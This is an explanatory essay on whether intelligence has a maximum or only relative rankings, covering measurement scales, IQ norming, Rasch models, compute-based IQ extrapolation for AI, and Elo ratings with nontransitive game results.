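# Whether Intelligence Has a Peak or Only Relative Rankings

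## What it means for intelligence to have a rank, an amount or a peak

Intelligence usually means a broad mental ability to learn quickly, reason well and cope with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tested it in humans for more than a century, biologists look for it in other animals, and computer scientists use it to compare machines. Most of their findings are comparisons, such as one child outscoring her classmates or one program beating another. Researchers disagree about whether these comparisons rest on an underlying quantity, as comparisons of height do, and about whether there could be a greatest possible intelligence.

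Whether intelligence can be ranked, whether it comes in amounts and whether it has a peak are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The philosopher Colin McGinn discusses a *Star Trek* episode about aliens, the Organians, who stand to humans as humans stand to amoebas. If humans are a billion times more intelligent than an amoeba, then Organians are a billion times more intelligent than humans. This comparison assumes that intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied. In *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn (2025) doubts that such beings are possible, because he thinks intelligence has an upper limit, much as skill at checkers does when a player has grasped the whole game and cannot improve. That is a claim about the top of an order, and its truth doesn't depend on whether "a billion times more intelligent" means anything. Near the end of the essay, McGinn again treats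 intelligence as an amount when he guesses that humans are "about nine tenths of the way there".

One question is whether intelligence has amounts or only a ranking. A ranking orders systems as more, less or equally intelligent without specifying how much they differ. An amount is a value on a scale where differences, and perhaps ratios, are meaningful. The other question is whether the ranking has a peak, which can be asked with or without amounts.

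### Three working definitions

Whether intelligence has a peak or only relative rankings can't be settled without first choosing the property by which minds are ranked. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A rival definition is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Today that mostly means IQ, a score that places a person within a larger group.

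The ranking of two minds can reverse when the definition of intelligence changes. A program that has practised a video game for the equivalent of thousands of years may beat every human at it and still learn very slowly. Legg and Hutter give the example of a young child and an adult. The child adapts quickly, while the adult knows more and avoids mistakes the child would make. Which of them counts as more intelligent depends on how much time the definition allows for learning.

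### Mohs, Celsius and kelvin

The usual terms for distinguishing rankings from amounts come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) blamed the disagreement on the word "measurement" and proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without making them less useful.

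The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is an *ordinal* scale. Talc gets 1, diamond gets 10, and a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number. The numbers carry no other information. Corundum, at 9, is one step below diamond and one step above topaz, but that doesn't mean the two steps are equal. A geologist could renumber the ten minerals 1, 2, 5, 70 and so on, and the new scale would be as good as the old one as long as harder minerals still had higher numbers. Such a renumbering is an *order-preserving rescaling*.

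Celsius is an *interval* scale. Equal differences on the scale represent equal changes in temperature, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as warming from 50 to 60. Its zero is set by convention, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, and the first number is no longer twice the second. Values on an interval scale can all be multiplied by a positive constant and increased or decreased by another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

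The kelvin scale is a *ratio* scale because it starts from a true zero of temperature. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one has about 1.1 times the temperature of the other in any unit with the same zero. Only multiplying every temperature by the same positive constant preserves both their order and their ratios.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. He added that psychologists try to make them approximate interval scales, and that psychologists don't need to define zero intelligence because the differences between people are small compared with how much intelligence they all have. This reasoning assumes that intelligence comes in amounts, since a pure ranking has no amounts to compare. It also works only within one species. The zero is harder to ignore when comparing humans with amoebas, or with a machine far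 ahead of both.

A property first measured only by rank may later be measured in amounts. Mohs used scratch tests to rank minerals by hardness, but other hardness tests, such as those of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, allow ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. On a scale based on the volume of material a standard scratch removes, corundum scores 1,000 and diamond 140,000, although Mohs ranked them next to each other.

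Some researchers who evaluate AI systems want to make the same change to how intelligence is measured. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that the field should aim for ratio scales with an absolute zero, and it rates how much of each ability a test question demands, from 0 (none) up to 5. The paper concedes that its written rubrics only put example questions in order and that the ratings are always whole numbers. The rubrics alone therefore do not establish the ratio scale the designers intended.

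In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the levels a firmer meaning by tying them to the share of people who succeed. If a fraction *p* of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is −log *p*, to a base that they estimate separately for each ability. With base 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. The steps are equal in terms of rarity among humans, since each one divides the number of successful people by ten. It takes a further argument to show that a question only one person in a hundred can answer demands twice as much intelligence as one that one person in ten can answer. Romero and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that many respectable scales began as agreements about a unit, such as the metre.

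The newest attempt, *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), does not use a human population. It gives language models sequences to continue and measures the difficulty of each in bits. Difficulty combines the information needed to describe the hidden pattern with the logarithm of the number of steps needed to produce the continuation from that description, both calculated with a reference language model. A model's ability is then a number of bits, from zero up, with no maximum. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search that a general method might need to find the pattern. This is a real unit, and in trials with twelve models, success fell as the bits rose. But a 20-bit problem is twice as hard as a 10-bit problem if we count bits, and 1,024 times as hard if we count search steps. Both counts put the problems in the same order, and someone still has to decide which one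 is the amount of intelligence.

### Peaks, ceilings and undominated agents

A *peak* is an agent at least as intelligent as every other agent in a given class. A class can have several peaks. In tic-tac-toe, for example, players who follow different perfect strategies are tied for best. A *ceiling* is a level that no agent in the class exceeds, whether or not any agent reaches it.

Whether a scale has a top does not depend on whether it has units. The Mohs hardness scale has no units, but it has a top, because diamond scratches the other nine minerals and none of them scratches it. Length has units but no top, because for any length there is a longer one. Speed has units and a ceiling, the speed of light, but it has no peak for objects with mass, because they can always get closer to that ceiling but never reach it.

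Intelligence could have a limit without having a highest level, as the case of speed shows. Minds might improve forever in ever smaller steps, at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, each followed by a better one but none reaching 1. McGinn writes as though a limit and a highest level were the same. His comparison with checkers supports the stronger claim that there is a highest level and players can reach it.

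A peak also presupposes that the agents can be ordered. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes measurement as mapping a relation among systems, such as "is at least as capable as", to the relation "greater than or equal to" among numbers. The mapping works only if the relation among systems behaves like the one among numbers. Any two systems must be comparable, and if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

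Comparability can easily fail once there is more than one task. Suppose three programs, Ada, Bo and Cy, play chess and translate poetry. Ada is best at chess and Bo is second, while Bo is best at translation and Ada is second. Cy is last at both. Ada and Bo each *dominate* Cy, meaning that each does at least as well as Cy on every task and better on at least one. Neither Ada nor Bo dominates the other, so both are *undominated agents*, meaning that no other program dominates them. If dominance is the only ground for calling one program more intelligent than another, this class has two undominated agents and no peak. It would have a peak if someone decided how much chess counts relative to translation, or if a fourth program played chess as well as Ada and translated as well as Bo.

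A finite class of agents with a single ranking always has a peak. If we start with any agent and keep moving to a better one, we can never return to an earlier agent, so we must eventually reach one that no other agent outranks. If dominance is the only order, the same process ends at an agent that no other agent dominates. A peak may fail to exist only if the class is infinite or its members do not all fit into one ranking.

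### What survives a change of numbers

A ranking of intelligence doesn't determine whether the scores have an upper limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play exists in theory and a perfect player has intelligence *I* = 1. At each time *t* less than 1, the best available program has intelligence *t*, so the best score approaches 1 with nothing that looks like an explosion. The same programs can instead be scored by 1/(1 − *I*), which gives 2 to a program at 0.5, 10 to one at 0.9 and 1,000 to one at 0.999. On this scale the best score goes to infinity as *t* nears 1, even though every program plays as before and keeps its place in the ranking.

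Unbounded scores can also be converted to bounded ones. If scores *x* start at zero and have no upper limit, replacing each with *x*/(1 + *x*) puts them all below 1 and keeps their order. So if intelligence is only a ranking, calling it "bounded" or "unbounded" describes only the choice of numbers, not the minds themselves.

The claim that a class of agents has a top member holds on either scale, because it means only that no agent outranks a certain one. On Hutter's second scale the perfect chess player's value would be 1/0, which has to be written as infinity or some other symbol ranked above every ordinary number, but the perfect player still comes first. If the class contains only imperfect programs that go on improving without end, it has no peak on either scale. The ceiling at 1 can also be expressed as a ranking if the perfect player is available for comparison, since every program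 in the class ranks below it.

Statements about the size of gaps can become false after the rescaling. Improving from 0.5 to 0.6 is ten times as large a step as improving from 0.98 to 0.99, but the rescaling turns the first step into 2 to 2.5 and the second into 50 to 100, so the second is now larger. The rescaling can also reverse the order of averages. A team of two programs at 0.5 has a higher average than a team with programs at 0 and 0.9 (0.5 against 0.45), but the rescaled averages are 2 and 5.5. This is why Stevens warned against taking means on ordinal scales, though he admitted that psychologists do it all the time and often learn something.

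| Statement | Ranking only | Interval scale | Ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is more intelligent than B | meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| No agent in the class outranks A | meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| A is the median member of the group | meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| One team has a higher average than another | no meaning | meaningful | meaningful |
| A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C | no meaning | meaningful | meaningful |
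| The scores have an upper bound | no meaning | meaningful | meaningful |
| A is twice as intelligent as B | no meaning | no meaning | meaningful |

Hutter thinks the original chess scale is more plausible. An extra 0.001 seems to him a tiny gain anywhere on the scale, and perfect play seems a thousand times better than a score of 0.001, not infinitely better. He may be right, but this is an intuition about amounts, and the order of the programs provides no evidence for it. Hutter also gives a reason to doubt it. Among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives, as split seconds decide races.

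Physicists use two similar scales for motion, called speed and rapidity. Both put moving bodies in the same order, but rapidity goes to infinity as speed approaches that of light. Rapidity is useful because rapidities add up when motions along a line are combined, which speeds do not. Each scale has its own use in physics, so nobody has to decide which is the real amount of motion. To prefer either *I* or 1/(1 − *I*), we would want a comparable fact about minds, something they do that adds up on one scale but not on the other.

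### Actual, buildable and conceivable agents

"The most intelligent agent" also refers to different agents depending on which ones are being compared. The best *actual* agent is the best of those that exist now. The best *buildable* agent is the best that anybody could make with the matter, energy and time the universe allows. The best *conceivable* agent is the best that can be consistently described, even if no machine could run it.

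In tic-tac-toe the three coincide, since perfect strategies exist and children learn them. In chess they may differ. Perfect play is fully defined as a search through every line to the end of the game. Hutter calls this search infeasible in our universe, but adds that there might be enough matter for it after all, though probably not for Go. He also notes that it is easy to design a game whose perfect player would need more atoms than are within reach. For a game like that, the conceivable peak exists, but no agent that could be built would reach it.

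There can also be a buildable peak without a conceivable one. Suppose a contest is won by whoever recites more digits of π before stopping. No conceivable player who eventually stops is the best, because another player could always recite one more digit. There may well be a best buildable player, if finite matter and time allow only finitely many different performances. If the contest also admits an imaginary player who never stops, and counts never stopping as a win, then that player is the peak of the conceivable class.

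The actual class is finite, so if its members fit into a single ranking, something is at the top today, but that is no evidence that anything must stay there. Hutter's claim that there is a maximally intelligent agent concerns the conceivable class. That agent, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, and he expects buildable machines to get closer and closer to it without matching it. He leaves open how far below AIXI humans are. He doubts that humans are already close to optimal at reaching their goals but says he cannot rule it out. Judging whether they are close requires amounts of intelligence, not just a ranking.

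## What an IQ score measures

Test publishers calculate an IQ score from a ranking of test takers, using steps simple enough to follow by hand. But the score looks like an amount of intelligence. People subtract one score from another, and some imagine machines with a hundred times the IQ of a human.

### From right answers to 100 + 15z

Suppose a ten-year-old girl answers 41 of 60 questions correctly. How good that is depends on how hard the questions are, so the publisher has already given the test to a *norming sample*, a group of children who are representative of her age group. She scored higher than 84% of them. On a bell curve, 84% of the area lies below the point one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average. Her *z*, the number of standard deviations she is above the average, is therefore 1, and her IQ is 100 + 15*z*, or 115. A boy who scored higher than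 only 16% of the sample has a *z* of −1 and an IQ of 85.

The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and the formula uses only one fact about the girl, that she scored higher than 84% of her age group. If the publisher squared every child's raw score, hers would go from 41 to 1,681, but she would still outscore 84% of her age group and have an IQ of 115. The formula also produces the bell curve, even if the raw scores bunch up at one end.

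Some tests skip the percentages and calculate *z* directly from the average and spread of the raw scores. *Consistency and Variability in the Growth of Intelligence* (Bayley, 1949) describes the IQs of an early Wechsler test this way. This method keeps the raw gaps between people, but those gaps depend on how many easy and hard questions the publisher happened to include.

Equal steps in IQ are therefore equal in standard deviations, which measure how widely the group's scores are spread. Someone who moves from 100 to 115 overtakes 34% of the population, while a move from 130 to 145 overtakes 2%. The scoring procedure doesn't show that both moves require the same gain in intelligence.

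The "quotient" in the name comes from an older formula. According to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*, the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon prepared a series of tasks in 1905 for pupils who were failing at school, and grouped the tasks by age in 1908. A child who performed like an average nine-year-old had a *mental age* of nine. Later testers divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old with a mental age of nine had an IQ of 150.

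This *ratio IQ* divides years by years, so a score of 200 does not establish that a child is twice as intelligent as the average child her age, though it may seem to. A six-year-old with that score performs like an average twelve-year-old. She is twice as intelligent as an average six-year-old only if average twelve-year-olds are, and the formula does not show that they are. The ratio also breaks down for adults, because test scores stop rising with age. If scores level off at 16, an average 48-year-old has an IQ of 33, unless the tester stops counting years at 16.

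Even a child's mental age is ambiguous. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in *The Mental Age Concept* that a mental age of eight could mean two different scores: the average score of eight-year-olds, or the score for which the average age of the people who get it is eight.

The spread of ratio IQs also changes as children grow. Bayley followed children in Berkeley from birth to 18, and the standard deviation of their IQs was under 7 points at age one and nearly 24 at age ten. If the average were 100 at both ages, a child who stayed one standard deviation above it would have gone from about 107 to about 124 without any change in relative standing. The *deviation IQ*, 100 + 15*z*, removes this problem by fixing the standard deviation at 15 points for every age.

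### Scores that nobody could have earned

Each deviation IQ corresponds to a rarity on the bell curve. If a score is *z* standard deviations above the mean and *z* is large, the share of people who score higher is roughly e^(−*z*²/2) divided by 2.5*z*. Because *z* is squared in the exponent, rarity grows much faster than the score.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
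|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10^40 |
| 6,455 | 424 | 1 in about 10^39,000 |
| 10,000 | 660 | 1 in about 10^94,600 |

The publisher tested 2,200 American children, 200 at each year of age, for the fifth edition of Wechsler's test for children. The top scorer among 200 should score about 139, and the top scorer among 2,200 about 150. Scores above that in this table rest on the assumption that the bell curve keeps the same shape beyond anyone in the sample.

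The top person among the eight billion alive today would have an IQ of about 195. Ranking people against each other therefore gives IQ a highest value, but that value depends on the size of the population. If the population doubled, the top score would rise by one or two points even if the new people were no cleverer than the old. One or two of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived would have an IQ of 200. Even if eight billion people lived around each of the 10^24 or so stars in the observable universe, almost certainly none of them would have an IQ of 300.

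Read as deviation scores, IQs of 300 and 10,000 both place their owner above all humans, but neither measures how far above. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and argues that we would have no idea what it could do. It might be a bundle of narrow programs that answer test questions superbly and do little else.

IQ scores can't show that one person is twice as intelligent as another, even well within the human range. A person with an IQ of 140 has twice the score of a person with an IQ of 70, but that ratio, like one between Celsius temperatures, depends on the convention used for the scale. With an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which some school tests use, the same answers would give scores of 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6. An IQ of 0 is 6.7 standard deviations below average, not an absence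 of intelligence. It is as rare on the curve as an IQ of 200, and the formula allows scores below it.

### The same answers against a different group

IQs can also change because the norming sample changes. The political scientist James Flynn found that groups who had taken both an older and a newer test usually scored higher against the older norms. From these comparisons he calculated that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers found similar gains in many other countries, often about three points a decade. This rise is called the *Flynn effect*. In some countries, such as Norway, it has since stopped or reversed.

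Publishers respond by testing a new sample and setting its average back to 100. If scores rise three points a decade, a woman who scored 100 against a sample from 1950 would score about 85 against one from 2000 with the same answers, because the later sample did better on the test.

The tests record performance as well as rank. Flynn could find the effect because later generations answered more of the same questions correctly. The amount of intelligence they gained is harder to determine. The gains were large on abstract puzzles and small on arithmetic and vocabulary, so a different mix of questions would have given a different total. If the trend also held before 1932, the average person in 1900 would score about 70 by late twentieth-century norms, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn thought people had since learned to apply habits of abstract classification that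 their great-grandparents rarely needed, and he didn't believe that half of the 1900 generation had been disabled.

### Thurstone's search for a unit and a zero

Thurstone used test questions, which stay the same when the group changes, to connect one group with another. In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925), he worked with the answers of 3,000 London schoolchildren and assumed that ability follows a bell curve at each age.

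One question, number 40, was answered correctly by 39.1% of seven-year-olds and 68.2% of eight-year-olds. It therefore sits 0.28 standard deviations above the average seven-year-old and 0.47 below the average eight-year-old. Since it is the same question, both descriptions must lead to the same point on a common scale:

M₇ + 0.28σ₇ = M₈ − 0.47σ₈

Here M is the average of an age group and σ its standard deviation. Setting M₇ to 0 and σ₇ to 1 leaves two unknowns, M₈ and σ₈, so we need a second question. Suppose a harder question lies 1.38 standard deviations above the average for seven-year-olds and 0.53 above the average for eight-year-olds, each measured in that group's own standard deviations. The two questions are then 1.10 standard deviations apart for the younger group and 1.00 apart for the older group, so σ₈ is 1.10 and M₈ is about 0.80. Thurstone used dozens of questions for each pair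 of ages and linked each age to the next, from three to fourteen.

His assumption was testable. If the bell curves had been wrong for one age and right for the next, the positions of the questions at the two ages would not have fallen on a straight line. They did so very closely, with correlations above 0.97. But stretching the whole scale, for example by replacing every value *x* with e^*x*, keeps the order of children and questions and predicts exactly the same percentages. The groups would then follow lopsided curves, and the distances between children would be different. Since both scales fit the data equally well, the unit depends on a preference for the bell curve.

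On Thurstone's scale, older children differed from one another more than younger ones did. His *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* shows the same pattern in school tests, where a unit based on the spread within a grade is more than twice as large for students finishing high school as for second-graders. If intelligence tests follow this pattern, a 15-point gap between two teenagers is a larger difference on his scale than the same gap between two small children.

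Thurstone called the method "absolute" because its scale did not depend on the raw-score units or their distribution. He explained in 1927 that he did not mean "measurement from an absolute origin" (quoted in Bezruczko, 2000, *Thurstone, Measurement For a New Science*). A year later he proposed such an origin. The spread of scores rose in a straight line with the average, so he extended the line back to the point where the spread would be zero and took that point as zero intelligence.

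Suppose that one age group has an average score of 0 and a spread of 1, and an older group has an average of 6 and a spread of 2. If spread is plotted against average score, the line through these two points reaches a spread of zero at −6. Measured from there, the groups' averages are 6 and 12, so the older children are on average twice as intelligent as the younger.

The last step is weak because people who all have the same ability show no spread, but their ability need not be zero. The line also has to continue below the youngest children tested, and Bayley's review of infant tests makes that doubtful. On several of these tests, the spread of scores was smallest at about one year and larger at younger ages. Those scores were not in Thurstone's units, so they don't directly refute him, but they are poor support for a spread that narrows to zero. Bayley also noted that tests for one-year-olds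 and ten-year-olds use very different mental skills, and she doubted that anyone could devise a single test in absolute units for the whole of childhood.

### Ability as the odds of a right answer

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that needs no bell curve and no norming sample. Each person has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*, both on one scale. The chance of a correct answer is

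P = e^(*θ* − *β*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *β*))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

The formula can also be written as a ratio. If *A* = e^*θ* and *D* = e^*β*, the odds of a correct answer are *A*/*D*. "Mia is twice as able as Noah" then means that her odds are double his on every question. Where Noah has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1), Mia has 89% (8 to 1), and where he has 20%, she has 33%. This comparison uses no reference group. In the first form, the same fact is written "Mia is 0.69 above Noah", so even in this model, saying "twice as able" rather than "better by this much" depends on which form we choose.

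The model assumes that only one trait affects the answers, that among people of equal ability, success on one question does not change the chance of success on another, and that the chance of success rises with ability along this curve, equally steeply for every question. It sets no upper limit on ability. It can't estimate the ability of someone who answers everything correctly, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better. Thurstone's method has the same problem, because a question that everybody or nobody in a group answers correctly has no definite position for that group.

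In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), the Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists treat abilities as quantities without having tested whether they are. A quantity has an additive structure as well as an order, as lengths do when two rods laid end to end equal a third. Michell says psychologists have theories about why one question is harder than another, but none that explains why the harder one should take exactly double the ability.

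He also describes a kind of evidence that would count. It comes from cases where a more able person tries a harder question and a less able person an easier one, because order alone cannot predict who does better. Suppose Ann has at least as good a chance on question 2 as Ben has on question 1, and Ben has at least as good a chance on question 3 as Carl has on question 2. If chances depend on ability minus difficulty, then

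*a* − *d*₂ ≥ *b* − *d*₁ and *b* − *d*₃ ≥ *c* − *d*₂

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives *a* − *d*₃ ≥ *c* − *d*₁, so Ann must do at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 1. This need not hold if abilities can only be ranked. Measurement theorists call this condition *double cancellation*, the first in an endless series of such conditions.

Michell argues that the distances in Rasch's model come from error, that is, from how often people fail questions they should pass and pass ones they should fail. Without distractions or lucky guesses, people would answer a question correctly exactly when their ability was high enough, and their answers would reveal only the order of people and questions. Better testing conditions would therefore make the measurement worse. Michell notes that in other sciences, we distrust an effect that disappears when observation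 improves.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had answered an earlier version of this criticism. They argue that researchers routinely test models like Rasch's against data and often reject them. Such a test checks the assumption of quantity only along with the model's other assumptions, but they argue that no science tests its hypotheses one at a time. They also regard Rasch's model as a version of the additive structure Michell wants that allows for error. They don't accept double cancellation as a requirement for measurement, because a badly worded question might mislead clever people into an over-complicated answer and so violate the condition even if intelligence is a quantity.

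Michell responded, in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, that he was criticising psychometricians, not their models. His stronger point is that test makers discard questions that do not fit the model, so a good fit partly reflects their selection. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, however, warns that any scale will fail the cancellation tests if the sample is large enough, because no behaviour depends on exactly one trait. A failure would then show that the model is imperfect, which was already known, but not that ability is only a rank order.

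The two sides disagree less about IQ than about how psychologists conduct their research. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that nobody can directly test the assumption that psychological attributes are quantities, and that many researchers simply add up right answers and call the total a measurement. Many publishers now use models like Rasch's to select test questions, but the IQ they report is still a person's position relative to the norming sample. Whether that position reflects an amount of intelligence remains an open question, and Uher (2020), in *Psychometrics is Not Measurement*, still lists the untested assumption among the field's main problems.

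### IQs for machines

An AI system can take an IQ test, and its result can be converted to an IQ in the same way as a child's. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which uses some questions kept off the internet, put leading models at about 90 in early 2024 and about 125 in the first half of 2026. Both scores are within the range of the human sample, but interpreting them like human scores requires assuming that the questions have roughly the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. AI systems often fail questions that people find easy and pass ones that people find difficult, so a model and a person with the same IQ may have very different abilities.

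One recent proposal extends the IQ scale far beyond the human range by tying it to *effective compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows tenfold, success on a typical AI test rises from about 10% to 90%. Among people, success on a typical IQ question rises by the same amount over about 50 IQ points, so the proposal counts each tenfold increase as 50 points. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases, and going from 100 to 3,000 would take 58. The solar system might allow only about 25 more tenfold increases through hardware, plus some from better algorithms, so by this estimate an IQ of 3,000 may be physically impossible.

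The exchange rate between effective compute and IQ points is the weakest part of the proposal. AI scores on a test that mixes easy and hard questions take longer to rise from 10% to 90% than the success rate on any single question in it, so comparing whole tests with single IQ questions is misleading. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates about 15 points per tenfold increase, with wide error bars, based partly on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on exams with known human results. TrackingAI's results also suggest 15 to 20 points, if effective compute grew about tenfold a year. The proposal allows anything from 25 to 100.

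The conclusion depends on these differences. If hardware provides 25 tenfold increases and algorithms provide five, the limit would be about 450 points above today's systems at Redwood's rate. At 100 points per increase, it would be 3,000 points above them, so an IQ of 3,000 would be possible.

The exchange rate relies on a straight line that extends past the human data, which end at an IQ of about 145. Up to that point, IQs based on rank agree fairly well with scores based on the difficulty of questions. Above it, there are too few people to make the comparison, and "IQ" becomes a name for the logarithm of effective compute. That scale may be useful, since it makes many curves of AI progress simple. But an IQ of 300 on it no longer means one person in 10^40, and it takes a new assumption to say that the next 50 points bring the same kind of improvement as the last 50.

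The argument's claim about a limit on computation doesn't depend on IQ. If physics limits how much effective compute a system can have, that limit is the same whether we label it an IQ of 600, 2,000 or 3,000.

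## Ratings from contests and shared tests

Chess federations rate players using only the results of their games, with no test questions or norming sample. Researchers now rate many AI systems the same way, and have also built scales that combine results from different tests.

### How an Elo rating predicts a result

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system for chess. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating *R*_A and player B has *R*_B, A's expected score in a game between them is

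E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A is rated 2,000 and B 1,600, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so A should score about 91 points in 100 games. A's expected score is 64% with a rating lead of 100, 76% with a lead of 200 and 99% with a lead of 800. This is nearly the same curve as in Rasch's model, with an opponent in place of the question.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed step multiplied by the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a step of 32, A would lose 29 points to B by losing the game. A win would earn A only 3 points, because A's expected score was already high.

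Elo ratings form an interval scale, like Celsius, because adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. A player at 2,800 is not twice as strong as one at 1,400, and a rating of zero does not mean an absence of skill. Any baseline works equally well, and researchers have chosen different ones. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) started every AI agent at 1,200, while Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, made the ratings add up to zero, so below-average players had negative ratings.

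Because of the added constant, ratings also can't be compared between groups that never play each other. If a chess club's members played only one another, the club could add 500 points to all their ratings without contradicting any result.

### When one number per player is enough

Elo's formula works perfectly only if odds multiply. If Dora beats Emil by odds of 3 to 1 and Emil beats Finn by 2 to 1, Dora must beat Finn by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that, when there are no draws, a set of ratings can reproduce all the win probabilities if and only if the odds multiply in this way for every three players.

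*Transitivity* is a weaker condition, requiring only that if Dora usually beats Emil and Emil usually beats Finn, then Dora usually beats Finn, by any margin. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet even this condition. Elo's method gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating and so predicts an even contest between any two of them, although paper always beats rock.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) showed that Elo ratings can also put players in the wrong order when their results are transitive. Suppose Dora beats Emil and Finn 60% of the time each, while Emil beats Finn 95% of the time. Dora is the best of the three in direct meetings, but if each pair plays 100 games, she wins 120 and Emil wins 135. Elo ratings follow total scores when all players meet equally often, so Emil is rated about 40 points above Dora. The Elo formula then gives him a 56% chance of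 beating her, though he loses 60% of their games. More opponents like Finn would make the error larger, which is one reason a rating depends on who else is in the pool.

Dora, Emil and Finn can be ranked, but no Elo ratings give both the right ranking and the right odds. Players can have a consistent order of who beats whom without having amounts of playing strength in Elo's sense. Anyone with enough game results can check whether players have such amounts, but the assumption that IQ measures a quantity is harder to check.

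### Cycles among game-playing programs

The Go programs that beat the best human players in the 2010s could not always be ranked in a single order. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at results for two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. The version with a value network, which judges positions, won 70% of its games against the version with a policy network, which proposes moves. The policy version beat Zen every time, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When the researchers also gave each program two numbers to describe its style, they predicted the favourite correctly in all three.

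Two years later, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) asked how common such cycles are. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next, with the last beating the first. The proof relies on strange players that use their early moves, before the game is decided, to signal which strategy each is following. The two players then look up in a prearranged table which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including enormous cycles.

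Nobody who is trying to win plays like that, so "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also examines samples of strategies from nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Go and the video game StarCraft II. It sorts the strategies into layers by strength and counts the strategies in each layer. The layers were small at the bottom, wide in the middle and small at the top, like a spinning top. A weak player can be weak in many ways, and two mediocre players may each have a style that troubles the other, but few strategies do well against every opponent.

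Games between humans show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used more than a billion records of online games and found the most cycles at middling ratings, roughly where most players are, and fewer towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues found that real games are often close to transitive even when odds don't multiply, and that rating each player with two numbers instead of one predicted results better than Elo.

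These findings support the idea that a game can have a clear top even if its middle has no clear order. But they come from games that people chose to play. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that people like games in which practice improves results and several styles are possible, and that this is why pure rock-paper-scissors never became a serious test of skill. A contest that nobody designed to be a good game, such as a struggle between companies or species, might not have a clear top.

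### Mr. Humman's top tier

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a small-town chess player named Mr. Humman denies that ratings mean anything. He thinks that he and all other players who have learned the key ideas form a top tier and differ only in style. When an International Master, Mr. Assi, visits the town, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating him. Tessa, a young woman, points out that such masters have ratings of at least 2,400, so Humman would need a rating of about 2,330. (By Elo's formula, a player rated 70 points below an opponent expects to score about 40%.) Humman loses badly without noticing how badly, then offers to become Assi's partner so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

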